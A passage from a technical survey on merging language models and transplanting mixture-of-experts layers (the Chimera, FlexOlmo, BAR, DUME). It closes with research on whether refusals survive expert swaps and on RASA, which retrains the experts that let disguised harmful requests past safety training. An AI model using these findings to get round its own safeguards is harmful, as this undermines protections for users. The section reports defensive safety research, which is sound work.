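They first measured how far apart the parents were. The difference between the weights of the two Qwen3-30B-A3B versions, taken as a vector, is 3.8% as long as the Instruct version's weight vector. For Qwen3-4B the figure is 7.9%, and for two pairs of models from earlier successful merges it was only about 0.6%. All of these distances are small compared with the roughly 141% expected for two models whose weight vectors are unrelated but similar in length.

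As in the DeepSeek experiments, weighted averages of these parents worked at every proportion, and accuracy and answer length rose abruptly within a narrow range. Here the rise came between Thinking shares of 0.6 and 0.7. *OckBench* (2025) likewise describes an equal mix of the Qwen3-4B versions as often unstable, with stable reasoning starting at a Thinking share of 0.6. The DeepSeek value of 0.504 is therefore specific to that pair of models.

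The share at which scores improved also depended on how hard the test was. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, most of the improvement came between shares of 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024 and between 0.61 and 0.65 on AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, the improvement began only at about 0.69. If the Chimera behaves like a merge that stops a little short of R1, it should do nearly as well as R1 on easier problems and fall behind on harder ones, and its AIME scores fit this pattern.

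Lan and colleagues suggest that merging resembles returning to an earlier point in the training that turned a direct model into a reasoning model. They suppose that late training mostly made the answers longer, which would explain why some of their merges were more accurate than the Thinking version while using fewer tokens. The idea is plausible for siblings in general, but they acknowledge that it has no mathematical basis yet and that the developers didn't train the Thinking model from the Instruct model.

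The most important result for the Chimera is that arbitrary choices worked nearly as well as established methods. In one such merge, Lan and colleagues copied the individual weights that differed most between the parents from the Thinking version, regardless of their layer or matrix. The resulting models still worked, and their balance of accuracy and length was close to that of the others. If the same is true of DeepSeek's models, copying a large number of R1's weights may have mattered more than choosing the routed experts.

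Merging sibling models can still fail completely. When Lan and colleagues discarded a random half of the differences between the Qwen parents and scaled up the rest to compensate, the resulting models lost nearly all their language ability. Scaling up pushes each remaining weight beyond its value in either parent, which copying never does. None of TNG's merges failed completely, and because such failure is possible, this is a real finding about the merging methods TNG tried.

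### R1T2 and the later Chimeras

In July 2025 TNG released a successor, R1T2, which adds a third parent, R1-0528, an updated R1 that reasons longer and scores higher. TNG (2025) describes R1T2 as about 20% faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528. It is faster because its answers are shorter, since all these models use the same computation per token.

R1T2 scores 70.0 on AIME 2025, the same as R1, while R1-0528 scores 87.5. R1T2 scores 77.9 on GPQA Diamond, between R1's 71.5 and R1-0528's 81.0. It is clearly better than the first Chimera, but that could be because it has a stronger parent. TNG's card on Hugging Face describes the construction only as "relatively fine-granular direct brain edits" and doesn't list which tensors came from which parent. R1T2 therefore shows that merging siblings can produce a good model, but it adds little evidence about swapping experts.

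TNG announced in May that it had detected no defects in the first Chimera. According to the R1T2 model card, however, the first Chimera used the reasoning markers inconsistently, and the fix is listed among R1T2's main improvements. Klagges and colleagues' test could not have caught a failure to start reasoning, because it supplied the opening marker itself. V3-0324's parts may not be good at starting to reason at the right moment when combined with R1's experts.

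Outside evaluations cover R1T2 better than the first Chimera. The card gives these scores:

| Evaluation | R1T2 | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot | 64.4 | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 |
| EQ-Bench, long creative writing | 76.4 | 78.1 | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| Vectara, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 5.5 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 |

R1T2's Aider score comes from Aider's user community. R1T2 beats all three of its parents only on hallucinations. The card has no EQ-Bench or Vectara score for the first Chimera, so nearly everything known about that model's abilities comes from its developers. According to TNG, the first Chimera had processed more than 160 billion tokens by late June 2025, which suggests that it is at least not broken in everyday use.

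TNG's *AI Research* page lists one more model, TNG-R1T-Chimera, an experimental storytelling version from November 2025. OpenRouter's *TNG* page describes it as a derivative of the first Chimera with more consistent reasoning markers, and says no provider has served it since February 2026. Neither page explains how TNG made it.

### Transplanting selected modules

TNG chose a whole category of tensors in advance. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried to find the few modules that matter for a task and copy only those. Their models are dense, so the modules are single weight matrices from attention or feed-forward layers, and the results are not direct evidence about experts. They paired closely related models, Phi-3-mini with its update Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-2B with its instruction-tuned version.

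The procedure runs the same questions through both models and records the average size of the numbers each matrix produces. It ranks the matrices by how much this average differs between the models, then copies the top *K* from the better model into the weaker one without further training. The measure ignores direction. If a matrix produces (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, the average size is 0.5 in both, so the difference is zero even though the outputs are perpendicular.

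Yoon, Yoo and colleagues tested the models on 50 problems from MATH-500, with five limits on the length of the answer and five values of *K* from 8 to 128. These are the best results for the shortest and longest limits:

| Pair | Answer limit | Recipient before | Donor | Recipient after | Matrices copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 32 tokens | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16 |
| Phi | 512 tokens | 36% | 40% | 40% | 8 |
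| Gemma | 32 tokens | 6% | 10% | 10% | 128 |
| Gemma | 512 tokens | 6% | 30% | 14% | 64 |

They describe the first row as a recovery of 300%, because the recipient gained three times the donor's lead. With 50 problems, each correct answer is worth 2 points, so the recipient went from three correct answers to six, and the donor had four. The 32-token limit also leaves almost no room for the step-by-step solution that the prompt asks for, so the score largely reflects whether a model gives its final answer in time.

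The way *K* was chosen makes the gains look larger than they are. For each row, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues tried five values of *K* on the same 50 problems and reported the best result. Even if copying matrices only changed a few answers at random, the best of five attempts would usually look like an improvement. They used one random seed and report no comparison with randomly chosen matrices, the most important control for the claim that skills are localised.

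The "selected modules" can also be nearly the whole model. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers with four such matrices each, so copying 128 of them replaces every matrix outside the vocabulary tables. The last row is the most convincing. The gap between the models was large there, and copying 64 matrices let the model solve four more problems, which closed a third of the gap. This is reasonable evidence that some of the benefit of instruction tuning can be transferred between siblings by copying only part of the model, but a random set of 64 matrices might have done the same.

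## Adding experts that were trained apart

DeepSeek didn't train R1's experts to work inside V3-0324, so TNG had to test whether they would. A developer who knows in advance that an expert will move can train it against a fixed copy of the model it will join, so that it learns that model's axes. The router still needs a row for the new expert, and the expert may interfere with others added in the same way.

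Most of this research starts from a dense model, whose feed-forward networks become the first expert. An "expert" here is a set of networks, one in every layer, trained on one subject. Researchers therefore know its subject from the start, whereas they have to guess at the function of an expert in Qwen or DeepSeek-V3.

### Branch-Train-Mix

Most later work builds on Branch-Train-Mix, a method Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2024. It makes several copies of one dense model and trains all the weights of each copy on a different subject. It then averages the copies' weights outside the feed-forward networks, keeps the feed-forward networks as separate experts, and adds a randomly initialized router.

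A randomly initialized router sends tokens to experts at random, so the combined model needs another round of training on all the subjects together. This is "without retraining" only in the weakest sense, because every weight in the model can change after the experts are combined. Fanì and Ersoy (2026) point out in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* that all the training data must also be collected in one place, which may be too expensive or break privacy rules. Symphony-MoE, which combined models with different pretraining, also ends with this round of training.

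An earlier, related method, Branch-Train-Merge, avoids the problem by keeping the copies as whole models and averaging their predictions. It needs no router and no further training, but running five copies takes five times as much compute as running one.

### FlexOlmo trains every expert against one frozen model

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed their system for organisations that want to improve a shared model but can't share their data, such as hospitals or publishers. The organisations never exchange text, and they don't have to train at the same time. The procedure has four steps:

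1. Train a public model on public data. Theirs is a dense model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, trained on 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each data owner takes the public model and places a second copy of its feed-forward networks next to the first, which gives a model with two experts. The owner freezes the first copy, attention and everything else from the public model, and trains only the second copy, on 50 billion tokens of private data.
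3. During the same training, the owner also learns the new expert's router row in each layer. The public expert's row stays frozen.
4. Anyone who wants the combined model puts all the experts side by side and stacks their router rows into one matrix.

The frozen public expert runs alongside the new one throughout step 2, so the new expert learns to add to what the public model already computes. All the owners train against the same frozen weights, which keeps their experts compatible even though they are trained separately.

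A router row doesn't start from random numbers. The owner passes sample documents through an embedder, a separate model that turns a document into a vector, and averages the results. If *S* is the set of sample documents of owner *i* and **e**(*d*) is the vector for document *d*, the starting row and the finished router are

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{d \in S_i} \mathbf{e}(d), \qquad W_r = \begin{pmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{pmatrix}$$

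Rows that started from random numbers ended up very similar to each other, which made the experts harder to combine.

One gap remains, because each owner's row has only ever competed with the public row. On a physics textbook, the mathematics expert and the educational-text expert may both outscore the public expert, but no training has compared the two with each other. FlexOlmo therefore gives each owner's expert a negative constant *b*, so that it has to beat the public expert by a margin:

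$$r_i \cdot u + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot u$$

The owners can also choose to improve the routers after the experts are combined. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble their private ones, and then only the routers are trained, on 5 billion tokens of those documents and other public text. This step puts FlexOlmo among the methods that train only the router. If the owners skip it, FlexOlmo meets the strict definition of "without retraining", because adding an expert adds a row to each router and changes no existing weights.

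### Which parts of FlexOlmo matter

Shi and colleagues examined the method's components in a smaller version with four experts, one each for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The scores are averages over eight groups of tests, and the last column covers two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH.

| Model | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Branch-Train-Mix, final training on public data only | 40.0 | 16.8 |
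| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| FlexOlmo without the negative constant | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| FlexOlmo without the constant or the embedder | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| FlexOlmo without training against the frozen model | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| FlexOlmo with router training | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts model, same training compute | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts model, twice the compute | 51.5 | 53.4 |

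Training against the frozen model matters far more than anything done to the router. Without it, the average falls by 8 points and most of the mathematical skill disappears, although a model trained only on the mathematics data scores 50.4 by itself. The experts trained without it all started from the same public model, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee that experts will work together after each has trained freely on tens of billions of tokens from a different subject. R1 and V3-0324 evidently diverged less, or DeepSeek's design tolerates more divergence.

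The Branch-Train-Mix row is a weak baseline because Shi and colleagues trained its combined model only on public text. The original method trains that model on every subject's data, which FlexOlmo's rules forbid. The ordinary models in the last two rows were trained on the pooled data. FlexOlmo matches the one trained with the same compute, which was enough to cover only half of the data, and scores 4 to 5 points lower than the one trained on all of it.

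The full version of FlexOlmo has eight experts, four of which run for each token. It has 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active, so each expert has about 4.25 billion, nearly a hundred times as many as an expert in DeepSeek-V3. The average improvement over the public model is 41% according to the paper's abstract, but 24% when calculated from the published averages of 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for FlexOlmo. The same calculation does reproduce the paper's other headline figure, a 10.1% gain over Branch-Train-Merge.

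### Taking an expert out again

An owner who withdraws, for example because a licence has expired, can have their expert deleted along with its router rows. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. This separation was much cleaner than the one Salomone and colleagues found when they removed families of experts from Command A+, whose experts had not been trained to be separable.

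Deleting the expert also removes the influence of the owner's data, because no other weight depends on that data. The optional router training weakens this guarantee slightly, because it adjusts all the router rows while the expert is present, using public documents chosen with the help of a classifier trained on the private data. The expert and the private data therefore still have a slight influence on the remaining rows after the expert is deleted.

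Some of an expert's training text can leak while the expert is in the model. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of every document, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a dense model trained on the data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. The public model, which was not trained on the data, scored 0.1% because some openings have only one plausible continuation. Shi and colleagues consider this leakage acceptable for some data owners. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits what a model can retain about any one document.

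### Routers that can take a new row

FlexOlmo uses the average document vector directly as the initial value of a router row. An earlier system, Nexus, instead trains its router to learn a projection from a description of an expert's training data to that expert's row. When someone adds an expert for a new subject, the projection produces a row from the new data's description, so the row doesn't start with random values.

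Nexus still relies on some fine-tuning after the expert joins. Nexus reports a relative gain of 18.8% when an expert is added with limited fine-tuning data. The gain was at most 2.1% for the initial combination of experts, where an ordinary router also gets plenty of training. This difference would be expected if the main benefit is a good starting row, because the starting point matters less after longer training.

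### Skills that need weights outside the expert

FlexOlmo's experts learned from plain text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They found that an expert could no longer learn everything it needed while the rest of the model stayed frozen.

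Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), starts from a 7-billion-weight dense model that had already gone through general post-training. For each of four skills they build a model with two experts, a frozen one that they call the anchor and a new one. The anchor has the post-trained feed-forward weights, while the new expert starts from the earlier, pretrained ones. More of the surrounding model becomes trainable at each stage:

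| Stage | What trains, besides the router | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training: further pretraining on subject text | The new expert | Mathematics, code |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | The new expert and the vocabulary tables | Mathematics, code, tool use, safety |
| Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | The new expert and everything shared | Mathematics, code |

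The tool-use expert shows most clearly why the vocabulary tables need to be trainable. It has to write function calls in a format that uses tokens the base model had never seen. With the tables frozen, the expert scored 20.3 on a test of tool use, compared with 19.6 for a model without tool-use training. Making the tables trainable raised the expert's score to 46.4.

A language model uses one table to turn each input token into a vector and another to turn the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The rows for a new token contain nothing useful until they are trained. An expert can change the residual stream between the two tables, but it can't give the new token a meaningful input vector, and it has little control over a score that depends on an untrained row. Copying only the feed-forward weights of the successful tool-use expert into another copy of the base model would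 probably not transfer the skill, even though the experts, the axes and the numbering all match.

Reinforcement learning had a similar problem. When Morrison and colleagues froze the shared weights while training the mathematics expert, its reward stayed flat. They suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward networks can store, while post-training changes broader behavior, including which tokens the model attends to. The Chimera's result is consistent with this explanation, since it had R1's experts but not R1's attention and scored well below R1 on AIME 2025.

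### Combining BAR's experts

Training the four models separately produces four versions of the attention weights and vocabulary tables. BAR averages these and keeps the experts separate. It then trains only the routers, on 5% of the fine-tuning data, with examples from every skill. In the terms used earlier, the experts are transplanted, the shared weights are merged, and the routers are briefly trained.

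Tool use fell only from 46.4 to 45.6 after the averaging. This is surprisingly little, because only the tool-use run was likely to change the rows for function-call tokens much, and an average over four models would keep roughly a quarter of that change. A shared weight may therefore need to be trainable while the expert learns, but may not need to keep its exact value afterwards. The router training may also have made up for some of the loss.

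Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with other ways of adding the four skills. The overall score averages seven categories: knowledge, reasoning, chat, mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| Averaging whole models, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Averaging whole models, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
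| Further post-training, one skill after another | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| Branch-Train-Mix | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| Retraining on everything, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Retraining on everything, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

The two averaging rows help show how long siblings stay compatible. After mid-training on separate subjects, the average of the models was close to useless. Branch-Train-Mix worked with dense models that had also gone through mid-training separately. It averages their attention too, but keeps their feed-forward networks separate and trains a router for them. Feed-forward networks can therefore remain usable side by side even when the models have drifted too far apart for averaging, which is encouraging for transplants.

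Branch-Train-Mix also scores 6 points higher than BAR on mathematics but 18 points lower on code. Morrison and colleagues think free training lets an expert get better at its own subject but makes it harder to combine with others. These results fit that explanation, but with only one run of each method, they could be due to chance.

### Replacing one expert with a better one

Earlier swaps did not establish whether a skill had moved with an expert. BAR includes a more convincing test. Morrison and colleagues trained two versions of the code expert, one on older data and one on newer data with reinforcement learning added. They then replaced the first version with the second in the combined model and kept the other experts fixed.

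| Expert replaced | Gain in its separate two-expert model | Gain in the combined model | Largest change in another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20.7 | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 13.9 | 13.0 | 1.1 |

The recipient gained most of the better expert's advantage, and its other skills hardly changed. In both cases, the donor was better than the old expert at a known skill, and the recipient improved at that skill. The swap involved some adjustment because BAR retrains the routers and includes the new expert's version of the shared weights in the average.

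The expert was also large and built for the slot, so the result doesn't apply to the small experts in DeepSeek-V3. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics expert only on mathematical examples, its chat score was 15.7, compared with 40.9 when they mixed in general examples. The developer of a portable expert therefore has to train it on the recipient model's general tasks as well as on its own subject.

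### Running fewer of the experts

All the BAR results so far come from a model that runs all five experts for every token. The router sets their proportions but never has to leave one out. These are the scores when it does:

| Experts run per token | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 44.5 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 42.2 |
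| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 |

With two experts running, the combined model is no better at mathematics than the initial model. The anchor and the mathematics expert scored 55.8 as a pair before the merge, so the right two experts are enough for the skill. Either the router often ranks the mathematics expert too low, or the experts now depend on the exact mixture that the router learned with all five running. The jump between three and four experts suggests that an essential expert often ranks fourth.

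This weakens the claim that BAR's experts are modular. Anyone can replace one, but the router can't yet select the few experts useful for a given token, which is the point of a mixture of experts. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that BAR needs better routing. FlexOlmo did better, since running more than four of its eight experts didn't improve its MMLU score further.

### DUME calculates the router

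Fanì and Ersoy's method, Dynamic Upcycling MoE (DUME), joins dense models without any gradient descent. The models start from the same base and are trained freely on different subjects. DUME joins them as Branch-Train-Mix does, but calculates the routers from sample text with ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear formula to data.

The experts need no special preparation. In two of their four test settings, Fanì and Ersoy used Llama and Gemma models that other researchers had fine-tuned for code, mathematics, multilingual text and instruction following. DUME is thus closer to combining models fine-tuned from the same base model than to adding experts designed to be combined.

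For one layer, let *X* be a table with a row for each token of the sample text, holding the vector that reaches the layer. Let *Y* have a column for each expert, with a 1 if the token comes from that expert's subject and a 0 otherwise. The best router *W* makes *XW* as close as possible to *Y* without large weights:

$$\min_W \; \|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

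λ controls how strongly the formula penalizes large weights. Each column of *W* becomes one expert's router row, and DUME rescales every column to length one so that a subject with more sample text doesn't get higher scores for that reason alone.

Take a residual stream with two numbers, one mathematics token (2, 1) and one code token (1, 2), with λ = 1. The formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

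The mathematics token now gets a score of 0.7 for the mathematics expert and 0.2 for the code expert. If each router row were just the average vector of its subject, the scores would be 5 and 4, which are proportionally much closer. The inverse matrix increases the ratio between the scores by discounting what the two subjects have in common.

Calculating the routers one after another would require passing all the text through the model again for each layer. DUME calculates them all in a single pass by sending each text to its own subject's expert in every layer, regardless of what a router would choose. The later routers therefore learn from slightly different vectors than they will receive in use. Fanì and Ersoy compared this with the slower procedure and found that the slower one had almost no benefit. The main directions of the two resulting models' internal vectors had a cosine similarity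 of at least 0.997 at every depth.

Both $X^{\top}X$ and $X^{\top}Y$ are sums over tokens. To add an expert, a developer runs text from its subject through the model, adds the new terms to the stored sums and solves the equation again. To remove one, the developer subtracts its terms. The developer can also remove one of five models from the averaged weights by multiplying the average by five, subtracting that model's weights and dividing by four.

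Fanì and Ersoy call this perfect unlearning, which is accurate for the averaged weights. But the stored sums for the remaining subjects came from a model whose attention still included the removed subject. Exact removal would require passing the remaining sample text through the corrected model again.

### How DUME compares with trained routers

DUME counts as closed-form calibration, like HARC, but HARC combines existing routers and DUME has none to start from.

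Fanì and Ersoy report that DUME outperformed the methods they compared it with across models with 115 million to 9 billion weights. In a reasoning setting, it averaged 104% of each dense model's score on its own subject. DUME could still have scored below the dense models on some subjects, since four subjects at 90%, 95%, 100% and 131% would also average 104%.

The calculated routers also make a good starting point for ordinary training. With further training on a combined dataset, the version built from 9-billion-weight Gemma models reached 109.9% of the dense models' performance, compared with 86.5% for the best competing method. Training is therefore still useful when the data is available, but the calculation seems to replace a large part of it.

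The main weakness of the formula is that the router learns to recognise a text's subject and gets no information about which expert best predicts the next token. A comma in a mathematics text counts as a mathematics token, even if the code expert would handle it just as well. DUME runs only one expert per token, so if the router misjudges the subject, there is no second expert to compensate. Someone must also sort the sample text by subject, which is easy for four specialist models but would be hard for 256 experts with no clear subjects.

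### Models that already have hundreds of experts

Adding an expert to a model like DeepSeek-V3 is harder than adding one to a dense model. The router selects eight experts for each token, and the new expert's score is ranked against those of 256 others. The new expert never runs if its scores are slightly too low, and slightly higher scores can make it displace a trained expert on every token. FlexOlmo uses a negative constant to set a margin over a single public expert, but a model like DeepSeek-V3 has no fixed expert against which to set that margin.

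TNG Technology Consulting, the company behind the Chimera, moved from swapping experts to adding them in *Bring Your Own Expert! Extending MoE Models with New Domain Expertise* (2026). *LEGO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds experts through further training. Training on a new subject can overwrite a router that already works, so *LEGO* pushes tokens from the new subject towards the added experts and keeps the old experts close to their previous weights. FlexOlmo instead freezes the old weights completely.

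*XPERT*, also from ICML 2026, uses experts from a trained model to help train another language model. It looks for experts that are active across many subjects, on the theory that they contain general knowledge, then extracts and consolidates them. These steps need no training, but the new model is then trained with those experts as a starting point, so good results wouldn't show that the experts work in a new model without further training.

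The choice of experts is also questionable. Experts could be constantly active because they do a job such as formatting answers, as may be true of the standing committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues found. Comparing the busy experts with randomly chosen ones from the same donor would show whether the busy ones contain anything special.

### Cost, retained skill and interference

The FlexOlmo and BAR results show directly how much skill remains when separately trained experts are combined. The third column below gives the score of a separate model trained for the subject, which is a dense model for FlexOlmo and the anchor with one new expert for BAR. The combined FlexOlmo model has eight experts and was scored without router training.

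| Method and skill | Starting model | Separate model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo, mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| FlexOlmo, code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| FlexOlmo, news writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| FlexOlmo, poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 60.1 |
| BAR, mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| BAR, code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| BAR, tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

Most of each skill remains after separately trained experts are combined, with poetry the clearest exception. BAR keeps slightly more than FlexOlmo, but it also runs every expert and trains its routers on examples of each skill.

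The losses appear in abilities that none of the new experts was trained for. On five tests with written answers, FlexOlmo's public model scored 58.8, the four-expert model 58.6 and the eight-expert model 53.2, so interference seems to grow as more experts that were never trained together are added. Training the router reversed the eight-expert model's loss, raising its score to 59.8, but its mathematics score fell from 52.1 to 48.5.

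BAR's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, even though the frozen anchor runs for every token. New experts can change what the model writes even when the expert next to them is frozen. BAR's two-expert models had already dropped to between 38 and 43, so most of the loss came from the separate training rather than the merge. Retraining a dense model on everything also lowered the score by 5 or 6 points.

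Combining experts takes little computation compared with running them. FlexOlmo uses 20 billion weights per token, while its public model uses 7 billion. BAR, with all five experts running, uses about 24 billion if its layers are the size of FlexOlmo's. This extra computation gives both methods an advantage in comparisons with dense models. In a larger test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The combined model averaged 52.8, while a dense model with the same training budget averaged 49.8, but the combined model needed 2.5 times as much computation per token. DUME avoids the extra computation by running one expert, but it has to average attention layers from models that trained without any common frozen part.

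Training experts separately saves compute when developers add skills over time. Suppose each skill takes one unit of compute to train. Adding four skills one by one, and retraining on all the skills so far each time, takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units. Training a separate expert for each skill takes 4, plus a little for the routers. But Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading the anchor means training every expert again, so developers can't reuse their existing experts with the next version of the model.

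## Whether safety training survives a swap, and who checks the result

Safety was one of the four skills that Morrison and colleagues added with BAR. It mostly means refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. BAR has a separate expert for safety, but most developers train refusals into a whole model at once. Someone who swaps experts between such models can't tell in advance whether the refusals will move with the experts, stay in the recipient or stop working.

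Experiments on dense models suggest that refusals depend mostly on the feed-forward layers, which are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. But mixture-of-experts models can also learn safe behavior through their routers, and a swap like the Chimera's separates the experts from the routers they trained with.

### Refusals in dense siblings

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests which weights make a model refuse requests by copying parts of a safety-trained dense model into a sibling without that training. Its largest test used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The donor, RealSafe-R1-7B, refuses all of them, the harmless ones by mistake, and the recipient, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answers all of them. Counting refusals, the unchanged recipient would therefore score 0 on each set and the donor would score 100.

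| Weights copied from the donor | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Both, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Swapping the feed-forward layers produced far more refusals than swapping attention did, although the feed-forward layers also hold several times as many weights. Even if the two swaps produced refusals of entirely different requests, they would account for only 69 of the 100. At least 31 refusals therefore need both parts together, or weights that neither swap moved, such as the vocabulary tables.

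Copying more layers didn't always increase refusals. When Zong and colleagues added the feed-forward layers in seven blocks, refusals of harmful requests reached 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with all seven. A difference of three could be chance, but adding a block also reduced refusals at some point in five of their six smaller tests.

By analogy with dense models, the Chimera's refusals should resemble R1's more than V3-0324's, because its routed experts come from R1. The analogy is loose because dense models have no router, and the Chimera also takes its shared experts and dense layers from V3-0324.

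### Safety training that works by rerouting

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied the router's part in safety. They collected pairs of requests with the same harmful aim: a plain version that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. For each expert *e* in layer *l*, they compared how often it runs on the two versions:

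$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain})$$

An expert that runs on 30% of the disguised requests and 10% of the plain ones scores 0.2. Liang and colleagues call the highest-scoring experts safety-critical. The name is slightly misleading, because these experts are the ones most active when the safeguards fail, and they don't necessarily produce the refusals.

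Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which can change every weight, made OLMoE respond harmlessly to nearly all the disguised requests. To find out how, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original model selected while reading each request. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts while reading, but let it write its answer normally. The table gives the fraction of harmless responses for three types of disguise. RASA is Liang and colleagues' training method.

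| Disguise | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Ordinary, original routing forced | RASA | RASA, original routing forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Type 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Type 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the original routing, the ordinarily trained model lost between 51% and 73% of its improvement. Liang and colleagues conclude that much of the training taught the router to send disguised requests to experts that already responded safely, and left the faulty experts largely unchanged. The remaining improvement suggests that training also partly repaired the experts.

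The comparison with RASA is not decisive. RASA trains the router to stay close to its original behaviour, while ordinary training shifted the routing five to nine times as far, so forcing the original routing disturbs the RASA model much less. Some of the ordinary model's loss could come from running its experts in combinations they hadn't trained in, and not only from the return of faulty experts. Testing both models on harmless questions under forced routing would help separate these explanations.

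### How RASA repairs experts

RASA prevents the shortcut by never training experts and routers at the same time. Each round has three steps:

1. Test the request pairs again, keep those where the model still refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one, and find the safety-critical experts.
2. Freeze the routers and all other experts, and train the safety-critical experts to refuse the disguised requests.
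3. Freeze all the experts, and train the routers to treat disguised requests like plain ones.

The third step minimises the divergence between the average routing probabilities for the two versions, averaged over the *L* layers:

$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p^{\,(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\big\|\, \bar p^{\,(l)}_{\text{disguised}}\big)$$

After three rounds of training on all three disguises, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless responses to 100% of the disguised test requests, up from between 4% and 9%. OLMoE reached 98% to 100%, or 93% to 96% according to a stricter judge. Scores on general tests such as MMLU and GSM8K didn't drop. Qwen wrongly refused 24% of the harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in XSTest, up from 5%, compared with 50% to 97% after ordinary safety training.

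The repair is fairly specific to the disguises in the training data. After training on only the third type of disguise, Qwen responded harmlessly to 0% and 6% of requests that used the other two. Even after a version of the training designed for multi-turn conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, only about half of those conversations ended harmlessly. Liang and colleagues confirmed the main results on Mixtral 8x7B but haven't tested a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

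### Moving the repaired experts

Liang and colleagues also made a transplant. They copied only the repaired experts into the original OLMoE, which kept its own routers, and the fraction of harmless responses rose from 0.10 to 0.74. In another test, they returned the same experts in the RASA model to their original weights, and it fell from 1.00 to 0.31. RASA changes nothing besides the selected experts and the routers, so together the tests give a rough estimate of what each part contributes:

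| | Original experts | Repaired experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original routers | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Retrained routers | 0.31 | 1.00 |

This is some of the best evidence in the five cases that a behaviour can move with a selected group of experts. The donor was better at a measurable task, and the recipient improved at that task without further training. But leaving the routers behind lowered the score by 26 points, even though RASA had changed the routing only slightly. A donor with ordinary safety training, which relies more on rerouting, would probably lose more.

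However, the repair was closer to retraining the early layers than to fixing a few faulty experts. Liang and colleagues describe the selected group as 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but by their own count, training selected 234 to 265 different experts in OLMoE, depending on the disguise. Between 86% and 96% of these were in the first four layers, which have only 256 experts in total, so training must have changed about four fifths or more of the experts in those layers.

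The control with random experts is also weak. Restoring an equal number of random experts to their original weights left the fraction of harmless responses at 0.92, compared with 0.31 for the selected experts. But most of the random experts had never changed, so restoring them could have no effect.

### How two safe parents can have an unsafe child

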